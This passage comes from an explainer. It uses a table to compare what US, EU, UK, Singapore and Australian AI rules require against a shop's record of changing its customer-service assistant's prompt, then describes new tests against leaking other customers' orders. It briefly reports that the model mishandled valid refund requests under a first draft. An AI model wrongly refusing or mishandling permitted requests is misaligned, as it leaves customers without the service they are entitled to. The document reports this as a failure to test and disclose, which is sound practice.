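| US order and memorandum | The prompt the shop added to another company's model | All four items on the minimum list, and any test for political bias |
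| EU Code | The prompt and part of a specification | The provider's own instructions, a full ranking of principles and an assessment of serious risks |
| UK cyber code and ETSI standard | A log of prompt changes, version control and a way to restore the old prompt | A security assessment and an inventory of the whole system |
| UK ethics framework | Documentation of the model, data and prompt | Proof that support staff understand how the assistant behaves |
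| Singapore's draft | Tests for wrongly refusing valid requests | Tests for disclosing data |
| Australia's change controls | Versions of the model, prompt and tests | Little, for a single edit |

The record also goes beyond what most of these rules require. For example, it includes the valid refund requests that the model mishandled under the first draft. A vendor could meet the US minimum without disclosing such a failure.

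The comparison also shows that the shop's tests don't cover one of the rollback conditions, which is that the assistant reveals another customer's order. The developer adds ten conversations in which a customer gives a stranger's order number, and checks that the order tool returns an order only if it belongs to the signed-in customer.
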